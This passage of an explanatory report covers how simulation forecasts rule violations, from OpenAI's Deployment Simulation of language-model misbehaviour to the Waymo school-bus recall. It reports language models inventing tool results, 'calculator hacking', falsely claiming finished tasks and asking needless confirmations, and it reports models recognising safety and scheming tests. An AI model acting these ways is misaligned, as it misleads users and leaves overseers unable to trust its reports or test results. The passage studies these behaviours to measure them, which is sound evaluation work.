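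None of these measures would reveal that all rates are too low by the same factor. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated surgical robots, adds the *mean bias error*, the average of the simulated rate minus the real one. This detects a consistent error, but errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a simulator that is 5 points too high for one policy and 5 too low for another has a mean bias error of zero.

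### Results from robot studies

Recent robot simulators rank policies well. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) replaces the usual physics program with Google's video generator, Veo, which predicts what the robot's four cameras would show after each action. The researchers compared its predictions with real results for eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and the success rates it predicted increased almost linearly with the real ones.

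*RoboWorld* (2026), which also generates the robot's observations with a neural network, closely reproduced a real-world leaderboard's ranking of eight policies in 100 hours of processor time. The correlation with the leaderboard improved with more trials, so a weak correlation can result from too few trials as well as from a poor simulator.

*WorldComposer* (2026) tested four policies on three tasks at several levels of difficulty and found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates. The points also lay close to the line on which the two rates are equal, so the simulator roughly predicted the rates themselves as well as their order.

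The small number of policies makes such correlations uncertain. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.9 across eight policies has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.53 to 0.98. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations across 16 combinations of method and task. If these were independent, a correlation of 0.9 would have an interval from about 0.73 to 0.97, but they share methods and tasks. Differences in task difficulty can raise a pooled correlation, as in the example with policies A and B, so *H2RBench* also checks the order of the methods within each task.

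All of these studies measured success at tasks such as moving objects, not compliance with rules. Policies are harder to rank by compliance, because most that reach this stage rarely break a rule. If one policy breaks a rule in 1 per cent of encounters and another in 1.5 per cent, a test of 200 scenes would often rank them in the wrong order, even with a perfect simulator.

### Replaying real conversations

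A developer of language models already has a large collection of realistic scenes, because users' earlier conversations show what people ask. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation that uses these conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

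1. Sample conversations at random from recent use of the current model, and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The part that remains is the prefix.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
5. Have another model grade each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a violation is the forecast.
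6. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model to find a train fare and then wrote, "Are you sure that's today's price?" The new model receives the whole exchange, including the old model's answer, and replies only to that last message. Continuing the conversation would require a simulated user, and in early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

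Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They studied four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven categories concern harmful content, such as hate speech, or sensitive conversations, and nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing a tool's results. They left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts do not cover those uses.

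The rates count violations per 100,000 replies, including replies where the violation wasn't possible. A model can lie about a web search only in a reply that involves one. If one reply in ten involved a web search, 35 violations per 100,000 replies would equal 350 per 100,000 replies that involved a search.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in violations per 100,000 replies. The first column of figures gives the rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

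| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

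In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low and in the wrong direction, but the method correctly predicted that the model would invent tool results about three times as often as its predecessor.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times larger.

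Williams and colleagues tested whether Deployment Simulation could predict the direction of a change, comparing it with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They looked at 13 cases of harmful content in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where it found no violations in any model. Without those three cases, the scores are 9 and 7 out of 10. Counting the ties as misses is fair, since a test that never finds a violation can't show a change, but 13 cases is a small sample, and only four come from GPT-5.4.

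With smaller changes included, the scores were 20 and 16 out of 27. Deployment Simulation gave the more accurate rate in six of nine categories for GPT-5.4. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

A simpler method is to forecast that every rate will stay the same as under the previous model. Deployment Simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), so the data did not support the team's main hypothesis. The median error, calculated from the published rates, is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

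Williams and colleagues point out that their method performed better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about. However, nobody knows before release which categories these will be, and the comparison favours the method because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all of them.

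The high correlation between forecasts and outcomes proves little about the forecasts' accuracy. On a logarithmic scale, it was 0.91 across three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with outcomes of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. Both are high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others in every model.

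The team also made some of its forecasts after release. It registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore could not have fitted the forecasts to those outcomes, but a developer deciding in March whether to release the model would have had only the first set. That set did not beat the previous model's rates on average either.

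### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The prefixes then matched real use exactly, so any remaining difference in the violation rate had to come from the simulated environment. They estimated the effect of outdated prefixes by comparing these results with those from GPT-5.2's conversations.

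The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its contribution, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves users. It has since corrected this difference. If it was the main cause, later forecasts should be better, but these results can't confirm that.

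In the median category, violation rates varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A violation at exactly that rate would occur once on average in a sample of 200,000 messages, but about 37 per cent of such samples would contain none. Detecting a new kind of misbehaviour requires more examples. The team assumed that its automated search would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, which put the threshold at about 1 in 35,000. Developers still need tests that deliberately provoke violations of any rule where a single violation would be a disaster.

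### Whether the model recognises the replay

Replayed conversations are harder to tell from real use than invented ones, which is an advantage for models that change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 5.38 per cent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.12 per cent of replayed ones and between 98.9 and 100 per cent of conventional tests.

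This measures what the model can detect when asked, but not whether testing comes up in its reasoning while it works. The team therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in a safety test. These appeared in 0.018 per cent of real conversations, 0.007 per cent of replayed ones and 26.8 per cent of tests for scheming, which check whether a model secretly pursues its own aims. Reasoning about oversight in general appeared in 0.12, 0.076 and 61.9 per cent respectively.

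The replays are much closer to real use than the conventional tests. However, the detector relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". A conventional test without such cues might also be harder to recognise.

### Using public conversations

Outside researchers cannot access OpenAI's private logs, so they would need another source of prefixes. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The users in those conversations had agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT.

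In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Tests with WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for a coin toss. This makes WildChat useful for a rough comparison but too unreliable for a decision about one particular rule.

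Sheahan and Carroll tested five models and found that 95 per cent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For GPT-5.1, the replays showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use, although the behaviour was new with that model and the conversations were at least a year older. An outside group could therefore have discovered calculator hacking from public data.

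The forecasts' errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents than for the other categories. These six include falsely claiming to have finished a task and inventing tool results. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two messages from the user, and 3 per cent consisted only of a greeting. Such conversations give a model few opportunities to break a rule about tools.

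### Replaying work with tools

Private logs don't contain tool results for calls the old model never made. Suppose the old model looked up a customer's order and then issued a refund. If the new model checks the refund policy first, the log has no result to return. Letting the new model use the live system could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to produce the tools' outputs. They tested this on records of about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the company's coding agent. The second model could consult the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up real outputs from similar tool calls, and read from network services without changing them.

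They then showed a third model pairs of sessions with the same beginning, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The model mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6 per cent of pairs without these aids and in 49.5 per cent with all the aids, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

A simulated session that looks real may still give the wrong violation rate. For example, if the simulated tools never time out, the agent will never repeat an order after a lost connection. The original session helps because it records such faults, but it becomes less useful when the new model's actions differ from those recorded.

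Comparing rates of misbehaviour is therefore a better test of a simulation than judging how real it looks. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions. It also published forecasts of how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent, but no comparison with how the model behaved in later use. For agents, the evidence shows that the method can reproduce known behaviour, but not yet that it can forecast a new model's behaviour.

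### Simulated users who are too helpful

When an agent must hold a conversation, developers often have another language model play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, examined this practice on τ-bench, the benchmark with airline and shop customers. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

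The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than people did. Four models built to imitate users or people made it look worse, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing rather than greater realism. For example, one of the four sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

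Simulated users made the agent's work easier in several ways. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's, and 49 per cent were polite, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's. Simulated users tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, while a person might only ask for help with a return "under Sarah". When the agent refused something, people argued, whereas simulated users often changed the subject politely.

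Cooperative simulated customers can hide violations. Suppose an agent must verify a customer's identity before changing an order. A customer who supplies every detail in the first message gives the agent no reason to skip the check, and it never does. When details are missing, it skips the check in 6 per cent of conversations. If 90 per cent of simulated customers and 40 per cent of real ones supply everything, the violation rate is 0.6 per cent in simulation and 3.6 per cent in deployment. The transfer gap is 3 percentage points, even though the agent's behaviour with each type of customer is the same in both settings. Simulated customers can also hide violations of a rule against waiving fees if they never insist on a waiver.

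Zhou and colleagues measured task success rather than rule violations, so the size of this effect on rule-following is unknown. Their participants were also playing a role, and someone whose own money is at stake might push harder. Customers' ratings cannot replace a check of the rules, because a customer who receives a forbidden refund will probably be satisfied. People judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures to be successful, though some of these may have been valid solutions that the scoring missed.

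A simulated user can also produce realistic success rates without behaving realistically, so a developer who checked only the success rate could mistake it for a good substitute for people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success at each level. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. But GPT-4o's communication style was among the least human of the general-purpose models.

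Better instructions may not solve the problem. When the team told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of the same tasks. A developer who scores both sets of runs for violations can correct the simulated rate, as with the school-bus scenes.

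### What regulators accept

Carmakers now need to convince regulators that their simulators are credible. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It adopted two versions because different groups of countries belong to the two treaties involved. UN Regulation No. 185 (the number given by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules) falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, described in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), falls under a 1998 treaty without mutual recognition. The United States, China and Canada voted for the second version.

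Reports differ on when the rules take effect. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected them to take effect in January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) puts the date roughly one month after adoption.

Manufacturers have to show that their cars obey traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to WAM. Their virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". A description of the draft by a company that sells simulators, rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, lists what manufacturers would have to document:

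- what the simulator covers, and its limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty
- estimates of its numerical errors
- an explanation for every discrepancy between simulated and real results

These duties describe the evidence required but set no pass mark, such as a minimum correlation or a maximum transfer gap. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, notes that the draft relies on an audited safety process instead of explicit performance figures. This makes sense for a rule that has to cover many kinds of car and simulator, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement. Two assessors could disagree about whether a simulator with a gap of 3.5 points, explained by sun glare, is still credible.

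A simulation's credibility also depends on the purpose of the test. A European Commission proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests in simulation, but they would be expected to stay within the simulator's scope and capability.

The forum is also considering virtual tests for other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports on a workshop in May 2026 where most participants wanted to start from the new rules on automated driving. They had not yet agreed on how to treat uncertainty, how large the safety margins should be or what levels of credibility to define.

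## Counting violations in the field and repairing them

Developers use tests before release to estimate how often a car will break a rule. Once the car is in service, every real encounter adds evidence, and they must decide how many encounters are enough to support a claim that violations are rare.

### How many clean encounters a claim needs

Suppose a fleet meets n stopped school buses and passes none of them illegally. Its true violation rate, p, could still be above zero, because a run of n clean encounters has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

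(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a violation. A fleet that meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week would need 15 weeks, not counting school holidays. One violation would raise the upper limit to about 4.7/n, and the fleet would then need about 47,000 encounters in total, or nearly 24 weeks.

Even a car that meets the standard will often fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a violation. The encounters also have to be independent and resemble those still to come, so a count that runs from August to November is little evidence of how the car will behave in snow.

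A software change can mean that the count of violations has to start again. Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the agency's inquiry. The next month, Waymo produced a software release that made some of its cars drive past stopped school buses. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that if such failures are new, a good record over earlier miles came from different software and did not predict them. Waymo began replacing the faulty release 11 weeks after producing it, so even a fleet with 2,000 encounters a week could not have completed the 15-week count.

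A developer can still use some of the old evidence by replaying stored encounters with the new software and looking for differences in behaviour. But a team that replays only the scenes it considers relevant to a change may miss ones that matter. Waymo's fault, for example, came from a change to something other than the school-bus rule.

### The fault behind the Waymo recall

NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October 2025 because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove past the extended stop arm on the other side. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking the driveway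 its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how far the fleet drove.

According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, the cars already had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

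Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then proceeded. In October, engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company decided to issue a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December as 25E-084. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the corrected software.

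The fault probably doesn't explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin's school district, which has had cameras on all its buses since 2016, recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, seven of the district's violations would remain unexplained. Atlanta's schools reported six cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

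### Five violations during the rollout

News reports differ on which update preceded five of the Austin violations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) mentions the 17 November update and then reports that five more incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated its software. A reader could easily conclude that the five followed the completed repair.

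In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's lawyers say the five violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had assured them that certain software updates were in place. The last of the 19 violations was on 14 November. All five therefore happened while Waymo was still installing the correction.

The five violations do not show whether the correction worked, because no public document records which software those cars were running. If they all had the old version, the violations did not test the correction. The letter of 5 November did mislead the district, since Waymo had only begun installing the correction that day.

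In its letter, the district reported an average of 1.5 violations a week and demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had complied, had a software fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo did not agree to the pause and said its updates had meaningfully improved performance.

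### Violations after the repair

The violations continued after 17 November. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. The district's police chief said this showed that the mid-November changes had not fixed the problem, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

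The violation of 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an unoccupied Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out.

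The correction described in the recall would not have prevented this violation, because the car stopped correctly and then acted on a wrong answer. A child at the bus stop is in the same danger whether the error came from the advice or from the car, so the violation belongs in the rate for the whole system. But it should not count against the learned policy in the same way as a decision to pass without advice.

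Remote assistance can also limit how safe the system becomes. Suppose cars ask for help at 20 per cent of stopped school buses and assistants wrongly tell them to proceed in 0.5 per cent of those cases. These errors alone produce a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, ten times the target of 1 in 10,000. Requiring two assistants to agree would lower the rate to 1 in 200,000 if their errors were independent, but both might misread the same blurred video. A runtime check that overrules the assistants whenever the car detects active signals would avoid that shared error.

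Austin recorded another incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Education Week (2026) reports that the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, after the district had documented 23 incidents in all.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the repair was complete. A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed.

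NHTSA has not published how many incidents it identified. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total and the manufacturer's count as confidential. The filing does list eight citations from the Austin district, fewer than the district's own count, without clearly explaining the difference.

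The public counts cover different periods and different kinds of event:

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta schools | Reported cases | May to 11 November 2025 | 6 |
| Austin ISD | Violations on bus cameras | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 |
| Waymo | Citations linked to the recalled fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin ISD | Documented incidents | School year to 23 January 2026 | 23 |
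| NHTSA | Incidents in its first inquiry | To November 2026 | Confidential, most after 17 November 2025 |

These numbers can't be added up because some events appear in more than one row. NHTSA may also count events that no police officer would cite. In NHTSA's questions to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the behaviour under investigation includes passing a bus that is only preparing to load passengers, for example when its stop arm has just begun to extend.

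### Waymo's replies

Waymo said in November 2026 that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations would be good evidence of improvement if the cars had met many buses with cameras that would have caught a violation. Austin's buses have such cameras, but reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car, according to Koopman. The period also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

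The earlier arithmetic shows how low a violation rate the claim could support. If Waymo's cars met 300 stopped buses a week in Austin over 20 weeks of term, they would meet 6,000 in all. With no violations, the upper limit on the rate would be 3/6,000, or 0.05 per cent. If only half of all violations led to a citation, the limit would rise to 0.1 per cent. Both limits would be low, but they would be five and ten times the target of 1 in 10,000.

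Waymo's chief safety officer also said the November updates had made its cars' performance around school buses "better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). He gave no violation rate for either group. He said Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that figure doesn't count illegal school bus passes in which no one is hit.

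Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. The two claims may be compatible, since Waymo's claim is about the updated software and Koopman's is about the record up to early 2026. Checking either one requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped school bus.

NewsNation reports that the Austin school district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025 and had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, or roughly one in 350. How Waymo compares with other drivers depends on its share of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Its cars did as well as everyone else if that share was one in 350, but ten times worse if it was one in 3,500.

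Even the total number of violations is uncertain. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* quotes a district official who put it at a little over 7,000, compared with 10,000 to 12,000 a year before the district's camera programme. If 7,000 is a yearly figure, about 2,500 would fall in the first 13 weeks of a 36-week school year. Waymo's share would then be about one in 130, which would make its cars look worse.

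Citations also affect fleets differently than people. Only about 2 per cent of cited drivers in Austin offend again, according to Koopman. A fine doesn't by itself change how a Waymo car drives, and every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake until engineers change the software. But a successful correction reaches the whole fleet within days.

One reader replied to Koopman that it may be worth accepting cars that do worse in rare situations if they cause far fewer deaths overall. This is a reasonable argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but a weak one against repairing the violations or keeping the cars away from school buses in the meantime. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using school bus tracking apps to avoid the buses.

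### Testing whether a repair worked

Incident counts alone can't show whether a repair worked. Suppose a fleet illegally passed 20 of the 4,000 stopped buses it met before an update, a rate of 0.5 per cent, and 24 more afterwards. The rate fell only if the fleet met more than 4,800 stopped buses after the update.

| Encounters after the update | Violations | Violation rate (%) | New rate ÷ old rate | 95% interval for the ratio |
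|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 24 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.11 to 0.36 |
| 4,800 | 24 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.55 to 1.81 |
| 2,400 | 24 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.10 to 3.62 |

With 24,000 encounters, the old software would have produced about 120 violations, so the update worked well. With 4,800, there is no sign of improvement, although the rate could have fallen by almost half or risen by about 80 per cent. With 2,400, the rate has probably risen. The interval comes from multiplying and dividing the ratio by

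exp(1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/24)) ≈ 1.81

which depends almost entirely on the number of violations. More encounters would not narrow it much unless they also produced more violations.

NHTSA's statement about Waymo is compatible with all three rows. About nine weeks passed between the wide deployment of the faulty release and the completed repair, and almost a year passed between the repair and the recall query. Even a much lower violation rate after the repair could produce most of the incidents, because that period was so much longer. The statement does show that the repair did not end the violations.

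Austin's counts are weak evidence of an improvement. The district recorded 19 violations in the 12 and a half weeks to 14 November, and four more in the ten weeks to 23 January. If three of those ten weeks were holidays, the rate fell from 1.5 to about 0.6 per school week. If the underlying weekly rate had stayed the same, a fall at least this large would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. But Waymo may have changed how many cars it ran in Austin or where they drove, so even a real fall in the weekly rate would not show that the cars behaved better at each bus.

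In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. An answer would provide most of the data needed for the calculation if it included buses the cars had failed to recognise and gave separate totals for each software version. Neither the recall report nor Waymo's public statements include this count.

A team also needs to sort violations by cause. Suppose 15 of the 20 violations before the update came from the fault it was meant to correct and five had other causes. At the old rate, other causes would produce about 30 violations in 24,000 encounters. If all 24 new violations have other causes, the update may have removed the fault completely, and the remaining violations need a different repair. If replay shows that ten of the 24 came from the original fault, the repair is incomplete even though the overall rate fell by 80 per cent.

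A repair can also look more effective than it is because companies tend to act after an unusually bad stretch, when some of the violations were bad luck and would not have continued anyway. Publicity makes the improvement look smaller, because people who have seen a news story are more likely to report the next violation. A camera on every bus removes much of this reporting bias but doesn't correct for the timing of the repair.

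Comparing updated and unupdated cars over the same weeks avoids both problems if the cars to update are chosen at random. If the old rate is 0.5 per cent and the new one 0.1 per cent, about 2,900 encounters in each group give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A fleet with 2,000 encounters a week would need three weeks for this, compared with 15 weeks to show that the new rate is below 1 in 10,000. A team may therefore know that a repair has helped long before it knows that the car is safe enough.

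Leaving a known fault in half the fleet for three weeks is hard to justify while children are boarding buses. The team could put safety drivers in the cars without the update and record what the software would have done. It could also use any period during installation when both versions are on the road, such as Waymo's 12 days in November.

### Why the case does not measure a transfer gap

Waymo has not disclosed how much of this behaviour its cars learned and how much its engineers programmed. The recall report describes a designed feature that acted on predictions about other road users. Those predictions may have come from a neural network and the decision to drive on from a programmed priority, but the report does not confirm either. Waymo says it successfully validated the correction before installing it, but it has not published a violation rate from simulation or the road, so nobody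 outside the company can calculate the difference between the two.

The case still shows that an apparently unrelated change can make a deployed system stop following a rule, and that violations can continue after a repair that passed the company's own tests. It does not show whether a learned rule is more likely to fail in this way than a programmed one.

NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in October 2025 into traffic violations by Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving, which requires a human to supervise. It began with 58 reports of incidents, including some in which cars ran red lights. Supervision makes such a count even harder to interpret, because it leaves out violations that the software would have committed if an attentive driver hadn't braked. To measure the software's compliance at red lights, Tesla or the regulator would have to count drivers' interventions as well as violations, and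 divide the total by the number of red lights the cars came to.

### From one violation to a repaired fleet

To repair a violation, the team first reproduces it in simulation and traces its cause by replay. The replay has to include everything that influenced the car. If a simulation of 12 January left out the remote assistant's answer, the car would probably wait correctly and the team would find nothing to repair. The team would need to include the answer to see that the problem lay in how the car asked for and used advice.

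The team then turns the single violation into a set of related scenes. In the Waymo case, cars met buses from side streets as well as head-on. Some drove past the first stop arm and halted beside the bus before passing the second, NewsNation reports. A simulator could combine four directions of approach, three states of the lights and stop arm, five waiting times and three traffic patterns to make 180 scenes. The team should hold some of these out of training to keep an independent test. Holding out scenes at random gives a weak test, because each will closely resemble one in training. Holding out all 45 scenes with an approach from a side street better tests whether the car has learned the rule.

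The family may also need to extend beyond school buses. In June 2026, Waymo filed another recall because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The school-bus fault also involved a wrong priority. A team that had looked for other situations where a reason to keep moving could override a rule might have found the priority fault in construction zones too, but not any failure to recognise the zone.

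The next step is to change the behaviour. For a learned policy, this means retraining on the new scenes together with a large sample of the old ones, so that the policy improves on buses without getting worse at everything else. For a programmed priority, it means changing the code. Waymo's correction stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over remaining stationary for an active school bus. A rulebook makes this kind of ranking explicit.

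The team runs the old and new versions through the same scenes for every rule, because testing only on school buses would miss any harm to how the car follows other rules. Testing many rules can produce false alarms. If a team tests 100 rules and flags any change that would happen by chance one time in 20, it will flag about five even if nothing has changed. It can retest the flagged rules on new scenes. The tests should also include situations where the car ought to move, such as a bus with its signals off or a bus driver waving traffic on, because otherwise a car that stays behind every parked bus would pass.

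Simulation will miss some faults, so the last step is to release the new version gradually. If a fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a week, a version on 1 per cent of the fleet will meet about 20. Those 20 encounters have an 88 per cent chance of revealing a new fault that makes the car pass one bus in ten, but only an 18 per cent chance of revealing one that affects one bus in 100. Extending the release to 10 per cent of the fleet gives 200 encounters a week and raises the chance of revealing the rarer fault to 87 per cent. With the whole fleet updated, a week of driving has about the same chance of revealing a fault that affects one bus in 1,000.

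Each stage needs a stopping rule, written before the release begins. A team might decide to return the affected cars to the previous version after a single violation in the first stage, since one in 20 encounters would be an alarming rate. Going back helps only if the previous version is safer. If it contains the fault under repair, as it did in November 2025, the cars may have to stay away from school buses until the team finds the cause.
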